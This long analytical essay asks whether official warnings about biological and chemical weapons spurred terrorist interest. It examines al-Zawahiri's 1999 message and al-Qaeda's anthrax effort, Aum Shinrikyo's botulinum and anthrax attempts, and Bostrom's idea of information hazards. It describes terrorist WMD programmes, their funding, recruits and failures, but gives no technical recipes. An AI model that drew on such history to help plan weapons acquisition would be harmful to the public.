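# Did Public Warnings About Weapons of Mass Destruction Increase Attackers' Interest in Them?

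## Warnings, attacker interest and how to test a link between them

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, which differ greatly in how hard they are to make and how much harm they do. Officials, scientists and journalists warn the public about them so that governments will stockpile medicines, train emergency crews and watch for unusual outbreaks of disease. Attackers can hear these warnings too, and since the late 1990s critics have asked whether some warnings drew terrorists to weapons they would otherwise have ignored. Companies that build artificial intelligence face a similar question when they describe how people might misuse their models.

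Most of the argument concerns bioterrorism. Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control specialist at the University of Maryland, put it most bluntly in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009). He argued that "severely overheated discussion" in the United States provoked al-Qaeda's attempt at biological weapons, and cited a 1999 message from inside the group. He also wrote that if terrorists ever succeed with such a weapon, American scaremongering will deserve much of the blame. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, mention the al-Qaeda case in half a sentence, as settled fact. They may well be right about it, but one message is weak evidence for a general claim about what warnings do, and "provoked" could mean several different things.

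### Interest, attempts and capability

Few groups have sought these weapons, and fewer have left any record of why. Wright (2006), in *Terrorists and biological weapons*, a history of American policy under President Bill Clinton, gives figures from a survey of 269 alleged uses of biological agents in the twentieth century. Most were crimes with personal motives or unclassifiable cases that usually turned out to be hoaxes. Only 27 were substantiated cases involving a terrorist organisation, and in five of those the group used an agent or tried to. Of the five, only the Rajneeshee cult's contamination of salad bars in Oregon with *Salmonella* in 1984 demonstrably hurt anyone, and it killed nobody. Carus (2001), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, called bioterrorism poorly understood and wrote that many analysts thought a mass-casualty attack was only a matter of time, while others disagreed.

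The 27 cases include groups that possessed an agent, tried to acquire one, threatened to use one or only expressed interest. Interest means evidence that an actor considered a weapon, such as a memo or a recorded conversation. An attempt means that the actor put money or labour into getting one. Capability is the ability to obtain, make and deliver a weapon that works. These distinctions matter because a warning could plausibly create interest quickly but does much less for capability, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and that written instructions do not convey.

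Blurring these levels can distort threat assessments. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by multiplying the estimated likelihood of their use by the projected harm. Leitenberg objected that the intelligence used to estimate likelihood was to include terrorists' expressions of interest, which almost never named a particular pathogen. If warnings prompt terrorists to talk about a weapon, and analysts then count that talk as evidence of a threat, the warnings will seem better supported even though nobody has come any closer to obtaining a weapon.

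Motives are the worst-documented part of the record. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the case-study collection *Toxic Terror*, Tucker complained that analysts had studied the technical hurdles at length, but that the motivational side "remains obscure". The project behind the book commissioned studies of twelve groups or individuals who had sought chemical or biological agents between 1945 and 1998, drawing on court files and, where possible, interviews with the former terrorists. Tucker conceded that an unknown number of incidents may have gone unnoticed because they caused no recognisable casualties.

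### What a warning could change

Suppose a group that already plans bombings hears an official say that terrorists could attack a city with germs. The warning may make the group aware of a weapon it had not thought of. If the group already knew about the weapon, the warning may convince it that the weapon is easy to make or would kill an enormous number of people. The American warnings strongly encouraged these beliefs. According to Wright, every interviewee on an ABC television programme in February 1998 gave the impression that terrorists could easily produce biological weapons and kill huge numbers of people with them.

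A third possibility is that the group switches weapons, which need not make anyone less safe. John Parachini, a researcher at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, told Congress in 1999 that attacks with conventional explosives had been far deadlier than chemical and biological ones, and that most of the few groups drawn to chemical and biological weapons could not overcome the technical obstacles. A bomb-maker who gives up explosives for a germ weapon that never works becomes less dangerous, even though his interest in WMD has grown. Finally, a warning may change how much effort the group makes, from dropping the idea after a week's reading to giving it money and its best-trained people.

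How much this matters depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis and colleagues point out that if they are few and sophisticated, defenders lose little by publishing an idea that is easy to rediscover, since those attackers probably have it already. But when there are many unsophisticated attackers, most may never think of even an obvious idea on their own. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, also distinguish between giving a bad actor a new idea and giving them the details needed to carry it out. They add that a lack of technical detail has historically held back weapons programmes, especially those of terrorists. Public warnings usually include the idea but not the details, so their most likely effect is on attackers' interest.

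### Information hazards and attention hazards

Most later writers use vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His everyday example is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the owners will be home.

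Bostrom's typology sorts information hazards by their effects and by the form in which the information travels. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea can be hazardous without any details, because a prepared developer can work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public. For example, if a residents' newsletter reports that the lock at number 12 is broken, a thief who reads it can go straight there instead of trying every door in the street.

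Warnings could help an adversary search the countless ways to do harm for those that suit his goals. Bostrom suggests that if defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals, and that the better the defenders have identified their own weak points, the more useful their conclusions are to him. He also describes an evocation hazard, in which a vivid account activates mental states that dry prose would not. This hazard is relevant to a decade in which thrillers and television carried many of the warnings.

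Keeping quiet about an idea can attract interest in it, because an adversary who notices the attempt to hide it may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

None of this shows that warnings have raised anyone's interest. Bostrom catalogued possible harms and declined to estimate how common or serious they are. His definition of an information hazard also covers only true information, and some prominent warnings of the 1990s were exaggerated. A false claim that a weapon is easy to make falls outside his definition, but it may still attract an attacker's interest and lead him to pursue a weapon he cannot build.

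### The American warnings, 1995–2001

The historical argument centres on one wave of warnings. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, widespread American concern about bioterrorism began in 1995, after the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway. Most of the dates below come from Wright.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo attacks the Tokyo subway |
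| June 1995 | Clinton issues a secret order, Presidential Decision Directive 39, which makes defence against terrorist use of WMD a top priority |
| July 1995 | About 400 officials from four countries meet to discuss chemical and biological terrorism; a former American weapons scientist says the question is "when and where" |
| 1995–1996 | A Senate subcommittee holds hearings on the Tokyo attack; its staff repeat the "not if but when" formula |
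| 24 April 1996 | Clinton signs an anti-terrorism act that tightens the law on biological agents |
| Later in 1996 | Congress funds training for local emergency crews |
| August 1997 | The *Journal of the American Medical Association* publishes a special issue on biological weapons |
| 16 November 1997 | Defense Secretary William Cohen warns of anthrax on national television |
| February 1998 | Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet weapons programme, describes it in the press and on television |
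| March 1998 | About 40 senior officials take part in a secret exercise built around an engineered virus |
| 22 May 1998 | Clinton announces new biodefence policies in a speech at Annapolis |
| January 1999 | Clinton speaks on the threat at the National Academy of Sciences and seeks $10 billion for counterterrorism |
| September 1999 | A Pentagon-chartered commission warns of attacks on American cities with engineered pathogens |
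| 2001 | Dark Winter, an exercise, simulates a biological attack |
| September–October 2001 | Letters containing anthrax kill five people in the United States |

Informed sceptics spoke up throughout. In September 1997 the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, reported that terrorists were less likely to use chemical and biological materials because these were harder to turn into weapons and gave unpredictable results. Wright found that the major media gave this side of the debate little attention. An attacker who followed American news would therefore have heard much more about the devastation these weapons could cause than about how difficult they were to make and use.

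### Four tests

The simplest test is whether attackers became interested after the warning. This test can rule out a link more easily than it can establish one. If a group already wanted germ weapons in 1993, a speech in 1998 cannot have caused that interest. When the interest does appear after the warning, the order alone proves little. A group may have discussed the weapons years before the earliest surviving document, and warnings have no clear starting date either. Leitenberg quotes a 1961 magazine article which predicted that nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare would devastate the United States by 1980.

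Evidence from timing is also the most vulnerable to confounders, which are third events that cause both the warnings and the interest, so that the two rise together although neither produced the other. The Tokyo attack is the obvious candidate. Paul Pillar, then chief of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, recalled that official interest in such terrorism "just ballooned after the attack". Terrorists read about the attack too, and it could have interested them without any warning from American officials. Alibek's disclosures could also have had both effects, alarming Washington while showing others how highly a superpower had valued these weapons.

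Causation can also run in reverse, with an attacker's interest helping to produce a warning. John Sopko, an aide to Senator Sam Nunn, proposed the Senate hearings after learning at an intelligence briefing in the summer of 1995 that Aum had visited a nuclear weapons laboratory in the former Soviet Union.

An attacker's own statements are more direct evidence of motive, especially if he says a warning was the reason for his interest. Private documents are better evidence than public boasts, which may be meant to frighten, but people also write private memos to win over colleagues or get money for a project. If an attacker repeats a claim peculiar to the warnings, such as how simple the materials are, he more likely got it from them than from the Tokyo attack. Even then, he may accurately describe how he heard of a weapon without explaining why he wanted it or how hard he then tried to get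 it. The surviving record is also skewed, because historians mostly have papers from groups whose members were arrested or whose premises were searched.

One test is to compare groups that heard the warnings with groups that did not. The Rajneeshees chose *Salmonella* a decade before the American wave of warnings, so at least one group turned to a biological agent without them. Warned groups that did nothing are just as informative. In April 1999, after four years of alarm, the terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins saw no evidence that any terrorist group was preparing to use WMD, with the "possible exception" of Osama bin Laden's. That suggests the warnings had a weak effect on the average group, though a strong effect on just one could do great harm. The comparison is difficult because the groups differ in so many other ways. Tucker argues that organisations with concrete political aims have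 avoided these weapons chiefly because mass casualties would alienate supporters and bring severe repression. A cult that expects the end of the world has no such worries, with or without warnings. It is also hard to find a group after 1997 that had not heard the warnings.

The last test, which borrows the idea of a dose from medicine, is whether more warning brought more interest. Warning can be roughly measured. The federal health department's budget for countering bioterrorism, one gauge of official alarm, rose from $15.9 million in fiscal 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999 and $278 million in 2000. But attackers do not respond to budgets, and they could have learned of the secret exercise of March 1998 only through later publicity. Interest is harder to measure, because the officials who issue warnings also look harder for signs of it and file more reports. Jenkins made this point at the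 same 1999 conference, saying that if terrorists seemed to be talking more about weapons of mass destruction, the reason might simply be that Americans were. Wright takes the al-Qaeda message as proof that he was right.

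## Whether American warnings led al-Qaeda to biological weapons

The message that Wright treated as proof came from a stolen computer. A looter in Kabul took it after an American bombing raid in November 2001 and sold it to the *Wall Street Journal* for $1,100, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*. But René Pita, a Spanish military specialist in chemical defence, and Rohan Gunaratna, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, write in an article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center that the *Journal*'s Alan Cullison bought two computers. The seller claimed that both came from the office of Muhammad Atef, who ran al-Qaeda's military committee until an American airstrike killed him that November.

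*PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years of terrorism* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) described hundreds of documents and videos dating from early 1997 to the autumn of 2001. One was a letter, typed in May 2001, asking Ahmed Shah Massoud, an Afghan commander who opposed the Taliban, to give an interview to a journalist named Karim Touzani. On 9 September two men posing as journalists, one with a passport in that name, fatally wounded Massoud with a hidden bomb. American officials told the *Journal* that the files were genuine. The Saudi newspaper *Al-Sharq al-Awsat* also gained access to al-Zawahiri's computer, according to MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media. The files are therefore unlikely to be forged, and the dispute is about what one message means.

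### The message of 15 April 1999

Ayman al-Zawahiri, an Egyptian doctor and Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Atef that he had read most of a useful book, and listed some of the facts it emphasised. The first was that the enemy had begun thinking about "these weapons" before the First World War. He wrote that, despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." by "repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to produce from "easily available materials". He added that the weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones, that a germ attack often goes unnoticed for days, and that defence is very difficult.

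Al-Zawahiri then wrote that, as he and Atef had "previously discussed", finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. So two of al-Qaeda's most senior men were already discussing the subject before 15 April. The message describes how their interest had begun, but it doesn't show when.

It is also unclear which weapons al-Zawahiri meant. Leitenberg inserts "[BW]", for biological weapons, when quoting the sentence. But Long War Journal (2005), a website that follows jihadist groups, summarises the same memo as a complaint that al-Qaeda had been slow to see the value of chemical and biological weapons, as opposed to nuclear ones. One of the books al-Zawahiri wanted was about chemical warfare. He seems to have had both chemical and biological weapons in mind, and only his point about late detection is specific to biological ones.

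He attached a reading list of articles from American scientific and medical journals, along with three books. The books date from 1921, 1949 and 1964, according to History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004), a blog post that quotes Cullison's later magazine article on the files. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), Leitenberg suspects that the book al-Zawahiri had just read was a 1973 volume. He also describes 11 books and 21 journal papers found in an al-Qaeda training camp near Kandahar in December 2001, nearly all from the 1950s and 1960s.

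This material had been in libraries for decades. If al-Zawahiri was telling Atef the truth, al-Qaeda had no particular reason to look at it until Americans gave it one, which is very close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

### What the programme achieved

Al-Qaeda moved quickly after the message. According to Long War Journal's chronology, the group's ruling council approved a chemical and biological programme on 7 May 1999 and gave it $2,000 to $4,000. The council put Abu Khabab, an Egyptian explosives and poisons expert, in charge of the programme, which was code-named al-Zabadi, Arabic for yogurt. On 23 May he and al-Zawahiri discussed making a nerve agent, and three days later al-Zawahiri praised his progress in a letter to the other leaders. In June Atef ordered a laboratory, and the leaders decided to recruit university scientists. Leitenberg writes that within several months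 al-Zawahiri had come to see the early work as "wasted effort and money".

The anthrax work depended on two recruits. The first, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, was a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council who travelled in Europe and wrote letters to al-Zawahiri. He reported that he had failed to obtain a pathogenic strain or vaccines, and he complained about money. Leitenberg notes that Rauf would not do any of the laboratory work himself. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

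His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army officer with a bachelor's degree from a California state university. Sufaat spent several months of 2001 trying to cultivate anthrax near Kandahar, according to the 9/11 Commission. The American invasion drove him out, and Malaysia arrested him that December. An Indonesian militant who had recruited him told interrogators later that Sufaat never obtained a pathogenic strain either.

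Accounts differ considerably on how far al-Qaeda got with biological weapons. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into American intelligence, concluded in March 2005 that the biological programme had been extensive and well organised. It cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an "Agent X", probably anthrax, but conceded that questions remained about the reliability of those reports. A member of the commission told Leitenberg that people should be no less sceptical of this intelligence than of the earlier claims about Iraq's biological weapons.

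Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who led the American effort after September 2001 to find out what al-Qaeda had, takes the programme much more seriously. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, he calls the anthrax project sophisticated and compares its scale to that of the 9/11 plot. Leitenberg called it "incompetent in the extreme" in 2009. Rauf's letters and the interrogation reports support Leitenberg's view of al-Qaeda's capability. The two men disagree less about al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons, since both describe a project in which its second-in-command was personally involved.

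### Cohen's bag of sugar

Leitenberg and others have proposed a television broadcast as the trigger. On 16 November 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen appeared on the ABC programme *This Week* with a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Leitenberg calls this greatly exaggerated. He estimates that a quantity more than twenty times larger would kill between zero and 95,000 people, depending on the weather, the quality of the material and many other factors.

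The evidence connecting this broadcast to al-Zawahiri is thin. In 2005 Leitenberg wrote that "other information" showed the message referred to Cohen's appearance, and his endnote cites a personal communication from someone he does not name. The Combating Terrorism Center article says only that Cohen was "possibly" the enemy in question, and it cites Leitenberg. It adds that a photograph of Cohen holding the sugar was allegedly found in Afghanistan, citing a 2004 book also by Leitenberg. Both pieces of evidence depend on him, and neither can be checked. Even a genuine photograph would not show when somebody in Afghanistan acquired it, which could have been well after the programme began.

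The wording of al-Zawahiri's message also fits Cohen's demonstration poorly. He wrote that the enemy had "repeatedly" expressed concerns about how easy the weapons were to make, but Cohen's demonstration, as Leitenberg and the Combating Terrorism Center describe it, was about how many people would die. Other Americans had been stressing for years how easy such weapons were to make or obtain. A Pentagon advisory board wrote in 1997 that chemical and biological agents were relatively easy to obtain, and Richard Danzig, a Secretary of the Navy under Clinton, called biological weapons "so potent and so cheap" and said the technology was readily available. The guests on ABC's programme in February 1998 gave the same impression. If al-Zawahiri was reacting to American warnings, he was probably reacting to these repeated claims rather than to any single broadcast.

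A later speech may have echoed Cohen's sugar bag. In February 2009 Abdallah al-Nafisi, a Kuwaiti professor, promoted an anthrax attack on the United States in a speech that Al Jazeera broadcast. He imagined one man carrying four pounds of anthrax to the White House lawn, and claimed it could kill 330,000 Americans within an hour. The small bag, the huge death toll and the setting in Washington all resemble Cohen's example. But al-Nafisi named no source, and by 2009 he could have picked up such figures from hundreds of places. He also had no weapons programme to run. Pita and Gunaratna nevertheless list the speech among the developments that had raised concern about a revival of al-Qaeda's anthrax work, so it became a reason for further warnings even though it may have borrowed from earlier American ones.

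### The case that warnings provoked the programme

Leitenberg's thesis does not depend on Cohen. In 2005 he wrote that inflated predictions "induced interest in BW in the wrong audiences". By 2009 he was making the stronger and more specific claim that the American discussion had "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts. He said that forecasters, through their repeated predictions, had in effect explained to terrorists why biological weapons would be useful to them.

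A good deal of evidence supports this. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, and it was mildly embarrassing to admit that al-Qaeda had needed its enemy to point out a weapon. Both men had the power to act on the idea, and the council funded it about three weeks later. The timing also fits the rise in American alarm, which peaked in 1998 and early 1999.

The mistake in the message may be the best evidence that American warnings led al-Qaeda to biological weapons, because people seldom make the same mistake independently. Al-Zawahiri believed that these weapons were simple to make, which was the standard American exaggeration. Al-Qaeda's own failures over the next two and a half years showed how wrong this was. A group relying on experience or competent advice would have been less likely to believe it. Al-Zawahiri could have found the same error in an old book or heard it from an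 overconfident colleague, but he himself attributed it to the enemy.

None of this shows that al-Qaeda would have left biological weapons alone without the warnings, which the word "provoked" suggests. Judging that requires knowing what the group wanted before the warnings.

### What al-Qaeda already wanted

Al-Qaeda was interested in WMD years before Cohen's broadcast. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, testified in a New York court that he helped the group try to buy uranium in Khartoum in late 1993 or early 1994 and arranged a price of $1.5 million. By comparison, al-Qaeda's ruling council later set aside no more than $4,000 to start the chemical and biological programme. *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* (Wesley, 2005) discusses both the uranium attempt and a manuscript by a man who said he had sat on the council. According to the manuscript, the leaders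 first wanted WMD as a deterrent against the United States. They judged nuclear weapons the most convincing deterrent and put one man in charge of a plan to get them.

That man was Abu Hafs al-Masri, also known as Muhammad Atef, who had been responsible for al-Qaeda's WMD plans all along. So al-Zawahiri's remark to him about only recently becoming aware of "these weapons" can hardly have been about WMD in general.

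Other signs of early interest are weaker than they look. The Combating Terrorism Center article mentions a WMD committee within the structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s, but cites no source and doesn't make clear whether the committee existed from the start or was added later. Long War Journal repeats claims by Michael Scheuer, a former CIA analyst, that bin Laden worked on chemical weapons with a Sudanese state company between 1991 and 1996, and that he bought three chemical and biological laboratories from the former Yugoslavia, which an Italian newspaper reported in May 1998. Long War Journal calls these claims extremely controversial.

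Bin Laden did declare that acquiring WMD was a religious duty, but he did so in December 1998, thirteen months after Cohen's appearance and four months before al-Zawahiri's message. Because the declaration followed Cohen's appearance, it cannot rule out an effect of the warnings. It does show that by the time al-Zawahiri wrote, the group's leader had already given its members a religious reason to seek such weapons. Harmouch (2026) treats that sense of obligation as central and traces al-Qaeda's work on WMD to its leaders' longstanding ambition.

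Abu Khabab is harder for Leitenberg to explain. According to Long War Journal, he had worked as a scientist in Egypt's chemical weapons programme before he joined Egyptian Islamic Jihad, which al-Zawahiri led, and taught the use of explosives and poisons there. He had been working on his own or for that group before April 1999. Al-Zawahiri therefore knew about chemical weapons through one of his own men, independently of what Americans were saying on television.

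Leitenberg briefly extends his argument to nuclear weapons, quoting the terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins, who has often said, "We invented nuclear terror." Experts can indeed imagine a kind of attack before anybody tries it. But Leitenberg cites no document in which al-Qaeda credits American experts with prompting its search for uranium, and Wesley attributes that search to a weak party's ordinary wish to deter a strong one. The provocation thesis therefore has to be limited to biological weapons, or at most to chemical and biological ones.

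### When the work on germs began

Sources differ by about two years on when al-Qaeda began working on biological weapons. If the work had begun by the summer of 1997, Cohen's broadcast that November came too late to have prompted it, and most of the prominent warnings came even later.

| Source | Start | What the date covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leitenberg, 2005 | 1997–98 | Efforts to obtain the knowledge and means to produce biological agents |
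| Leitenberg, 2009 | 1997 | Efforts to obtain and work with anthrax |
| A separate article from the Combating Terrorism Center | After the 1996 move to Afghanistan | An escalation of chemical and biological work |
| Long War Journal | April 1999 | The formal programme, after independent work by Abu Khabab |
| Pita and Gunaratna for the Combating Terrorism Center | May 1999 | The chemical and biological programme |
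| Wesley | Around 1999 | A biological programme |
| WMD Commission | About two years before September 2001 | An organised biological programme |

Most of these dates are compatible because they refer to different activities. Al-Qaeda members were training with poisons and crude chemicals well before 1999. The organised search for a germ weapon, with a budget and recruits, began in the spring of that year. Every dated document Leitenberg describes from the biological effort is from 1999 or later, including the conference material Rauf collected. Elsewhere in the 2005 study, he says al-Qaeda had been seeking anthrax for "2 or 3 years" before November 2001, which gives a start in late 1998 or 1999. He gives no evidence specific to 1997.

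The later date is better supported, and it also fits Leitenberg's thesis better than the earlier date he gave, because it puts the start of the programme after several years of American alarm. However, we don't know how long before funding the programme al-Qaeda first discussed biological weapons, and the surviving computer files would not reveal a conversation from 1996.

### The Tokyo attack as a common cause

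The Combating Terrorism Center article reports that George Tenet, who directed the CIA from 1997 to 2004, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in WMD to the Tokyo attack of March 1995 in his memoirs. If he means WMD in general, that date is too late, because al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium at least a year earlier. His account makes more sense for chemical and biological weapons, which al-Qaeda had apparently ranked below nuclear ones.

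The Tokyo attack is also the obvious confounder, but there are others. The foreword to Leitenberg's 2005 study lists four events that made biological weapons a preoccupation in Washington: American claims from about 1990 that such weapons were spreading, the exposure of the Soviet programme, the confirmation of Iraq's, and the discovery in 1995 that the group behind the Tokyo attack had also spent years trying to produce germs. The last three could have interested al-Zawahiri directly, without any American warning.

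Al-Zawahiri's message suggests that al-Qaeda got the idea that these weapons were easy to make from American warnings rather than from the Tokyo attack. He said "the enemy" had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to them, and he is unlikely to have used that word for a Japanese cult. The Tokyo attack was also poor evidence that the weapons were simple, since a rich group with trained scientists had killed far fewer people than it might have.

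Al-Qaeda began with chemical weapons, which is evidence against the idea that American warnings led it to biological ones. The earliest plan that al-Zawahiri discussed with Abu Khabab was for a nerve agent, the kind of weapon used in Tokyo, and the Combating Terrorism Center, in its profile of Abu Khabab, describes al-Zabadi as a chemical weapons programme. Videotapes that CNN obtained from Afghanistan showed Abu Khabab and his assistants killing dogs with what CBS News describes as crude chemical weapons. A group that had taken its ideas directly from Cohen would presumably have started with anthrax. But al-Qaeda's main expert specialised in chemical weapons, so it would have begun with chemicals whatever had inspired it.

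Both accounts could be right if the Tokyo attack alarmed American officials, they talked about it for four years, and al-Zawahiri heard them. The attack would then be the first cause, but he would have learned its lesson from the warnings, which added the claim that such weapons were easy to make. The warnings would have made a difference, even though they were a reaction to the attack. None of the documents from the Kabul computers mentioned in these accounts shows whether he learned about Tokyo from American officials, the ordinary news or some other source.

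### How much "only became aware" can bear

Al-Zawahiri's sentence is more plausible if it means that al-Qaeda had known these weapons existed but had not taken them seriously as something it could use. The literal reading is not believable, because he was a doctor, his own organisation employed a veteran of a state chemical weapons programme, and he was writing to the man in charge of al-Qaeda's WMD plans. All of them had surely heard of poison gas and anthrax. The less literal reading also fits Long War Journal's summary, in which he regrets that the group was so slow to recognise the weapons' effectiveness.

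"We" is also vague. It could mean al-Zawahiri and Atef, al-Qaeda's leadership, or Islamist militants in general. If he meant the leadership, one of its members was describing, at least some months later, how it had changed its mind. People often misremember how they came to an idea, and a dramatic story about the enemy's foolishness is easier to remember than a gradual change of opinion.

Al-Zawahiri was also trying to persuade others. He wanted Atef to find books and a specialist, and the ruling council was about to decide on funding. The Americans' fear of biological weapons was a good argument for them, whether or not it was what had first interested him. Al-Qaeda could treat that fear as evidence of what would hurt the United States, because Americans knew their own weak points best. A warning can therefore strengthen the case for a weapon even in a group that already knows about it.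 The American warnings may have helped al-Zawahiri persuade colleagues who did not share his enthusiasm. He may well have had such colleagues, since Wesley reports that al-Qaeda's leaders had disagreed about how sympathisers and others would react to a WMD attack.

Even on this more cautious reading, it is fair to conclude from the sentence that al-Zawahiri had heard the warnings and that they affected how he thought about these weapons or how he presented them to others. He had no obvious motive to credit the Americans falsely, and he didn't need to do so to praise the weapons, since he made plenty of other arguments for them in the same message. It is unknown whether Atef and the council agreed with him for the same reason.

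### What would have happened without the warnings

Al-Qaeda could have decided to pursue biological weapons without American warnings. Its attempts to buy nuclear material had gone badly, and swindlers had apparently cheated it several times. Wesley suggests that frustration with the nuclear effort may explain the turn to biological weapons around 1999. Mowatt-Larssen thinks the group intended anthrax to achieve the effect of a nuclear bomb in case it could not get one. Al-Zawahiri took from the book he was reading the claim that chemical and biological weapons were no less destructive than nuclear ones. That claim would have appealed to leaders who were struggling to get nuclear material.

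Mowatt-Larssen also argues that ease mattered little to al-Qaeda's leaders. He says they chose weapons for their effect on a target and showed little interest in crude poisons, even though these were within reach. If he is right, talk of easily available materials cannot fully explain the appeal of biological weapons. But feasibility must have mattered somewhat to leaders who wanted mass casualties and could not get a nuclear bomb. A weapon that seemed as deadly and much easier to make would have stood out to them.

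The warnings most likely made chemical and biological weapons a higher priority for al-Qaeda and perhaps led it to start the programme earlier, though nobody can estimate how much earlier. The group would quite possibly have tried these weapons within a few years anyway, given its aims, its failures with uranium and the presence of Abu Khabab. It kept its nuclear ambitions, and its leaders later consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists. At first it diverted only a few thousand dollars and some of al-Zawahiri's time to the programme, but by 2001 the effort had grown to include a laboratory and several recruits.

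"Specifically provoked" is therefore too strong, although Leitenberg was right to take the message seriously. The message is good evidence that American warnings contributed to al-Qaeda's interest in chemical and biological weapons, and weaker evidence that they were necessary for it. The only evidence that Cohen's broadcast contributed comes from an unnamed informant and a photograph that may not exist. Al-Qaeda wanted weapons that could kill on an enormous scale before the warnings al-Zawahiri had in mind, and it never became able to make a biological one.

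## How Aum Shinrikyo chose its weapons and read American statements

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo attack, had been working on biological weapons for five years when the wave of American warnings began. No other group in the record had so much money to pursue them while officials were issuing so few warnings. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, reportedly thought American talk about germ weapons was a trap.

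Asahara, a partially blind acupuncturist born Chizuo Matsumoto, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 his movement had about 10,000 members in Japan, including a number of young science graduates. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first taught that his followers could prevent the end of the world, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

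Japanese police investigated the cult's nerve gas, which had killed people, much more closely than its germs, which had not. Apparently nobody questioned the members in detail about the germs until 2008, when Richard Danzig, a former Navy Secretary who had himself warned about such weapons, began interviewing them. Bleek worked on the early stages of that project. In *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of the resulting report, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) warn that their informants had memory lapses and their own points of view. Several were on death row, the prison allowed no recordings, and Seiichi Endo, who had run the biological programme, refused to talk. The report therefore relies heavily on two men, Asahara's doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa and the cult's former spokesman Fumihiro Joyu.

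### Botulinum, baby food and an election

By Nakagawa's account, Asahara first heard of botulism in April 1989, when his fourth daughter was born and Endo warned that honey can give babies the disease. That autumn Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, threatened to expose the cult. Asahara decided to have him killed and asked his disciples what the most potent poison was. Hideo Murai, a physics graduate who later oversaw much of the weapons work, named botulinum, the toxin that causes botulism. The cult had none, so its members murdered Sakamoto, his wife and their one-year-old son by other means.

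None of this required an official warning. Murai's research had been on X-rays from stars, and Nakagawa had read about botulinum in a popular science article at school. Its reputation as the deadliest poison was common knowledge. Bostrom's attention hazard involves someone pointing a bad actor towards a promising idea, but Asahara already had a victim in mind and asked a room full of graduates for an idea.

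Aum went from wanting a poison for one man to pursuing a weapons programme after it lost the February 1990 election. According to Joyu, Asahara had reasoned that failing to win control of Japan at the polls would be a divine sign to go ahead with destroying it. His party ran 25 candidates and spent about $7 million. None of them won, and Asahara himself received 1,783 of roughly 500,000 votes. He then ordered four lieutenants to obtain botulinum. In a sermon that March, he predicted great misfortunes, including an attack with biological weapons.

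A CIA assessment from after the Tokyo attack gives less weight to Asahara's preaching and ties the weapons to his lifelong ambition for political power, on the theory that a devastated public would turn to him for leadership. Whether he was a believer or an opportunist, his rejection by Japanese voters turned interest into an attempt, and nobody has found an American statement that prompted it.

### Germs, science fiction and Asahara's moods

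Between March and July 1990, members sprayed what they thought was botulinum 20 to 40 times. Their targets included parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, not even a member who slipped into a tank of the substance and nearly drowned. Asahara had meanwhile summoned his followers to a remote island to escape a catastrophe he had prophesied. Although the weapon failed, the prophecy drew about 1,000 people to the island, and many of them took vows.

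That October police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the others dismantled the weapons facilities, including a chemical plant that Murai had begun to equip in the summer. Aum was therefore pursuing chemical weapons well before it lost confidence in biological ones.

The biological work resumed in 1992, and no one has explained why it resumed then. Joyu could not name an event that prompted it, and Nakagawa said that everything the cult did depended on Asahara's mood. According to a Japanese lawyer's summary of the court cases, published by the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), Asahara picked the new agent in the summer of 1992 by asking Endo which bacterium was more toxic than botulinum. Endo said anthrax. He had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine, and anthrax is mainly a disease of animals. Nakagawa recalled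 that Endo was confident and that anthrax seemed the simpler job. Aum's own expert thus encouraged the belief that a germ weapon would be easy, whereas al-Zawahiri later credited that belief to the Americans.

Asahara also took ideas from animated television programmes, whose scenes he liked to have people describe to him. His plan for underwater cities after a third world war came from one of them. At a meeting in about early 1993, as Joyu remembered it, he told his lieutenants to read science fiction and turn what they imagined into weapons. They discussed plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and several members visited the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla in Serbia to read about earthquake machines. They also believed that the United States had already built many of these devices, and these imaginary American weapons impressed them more than the real ones did.

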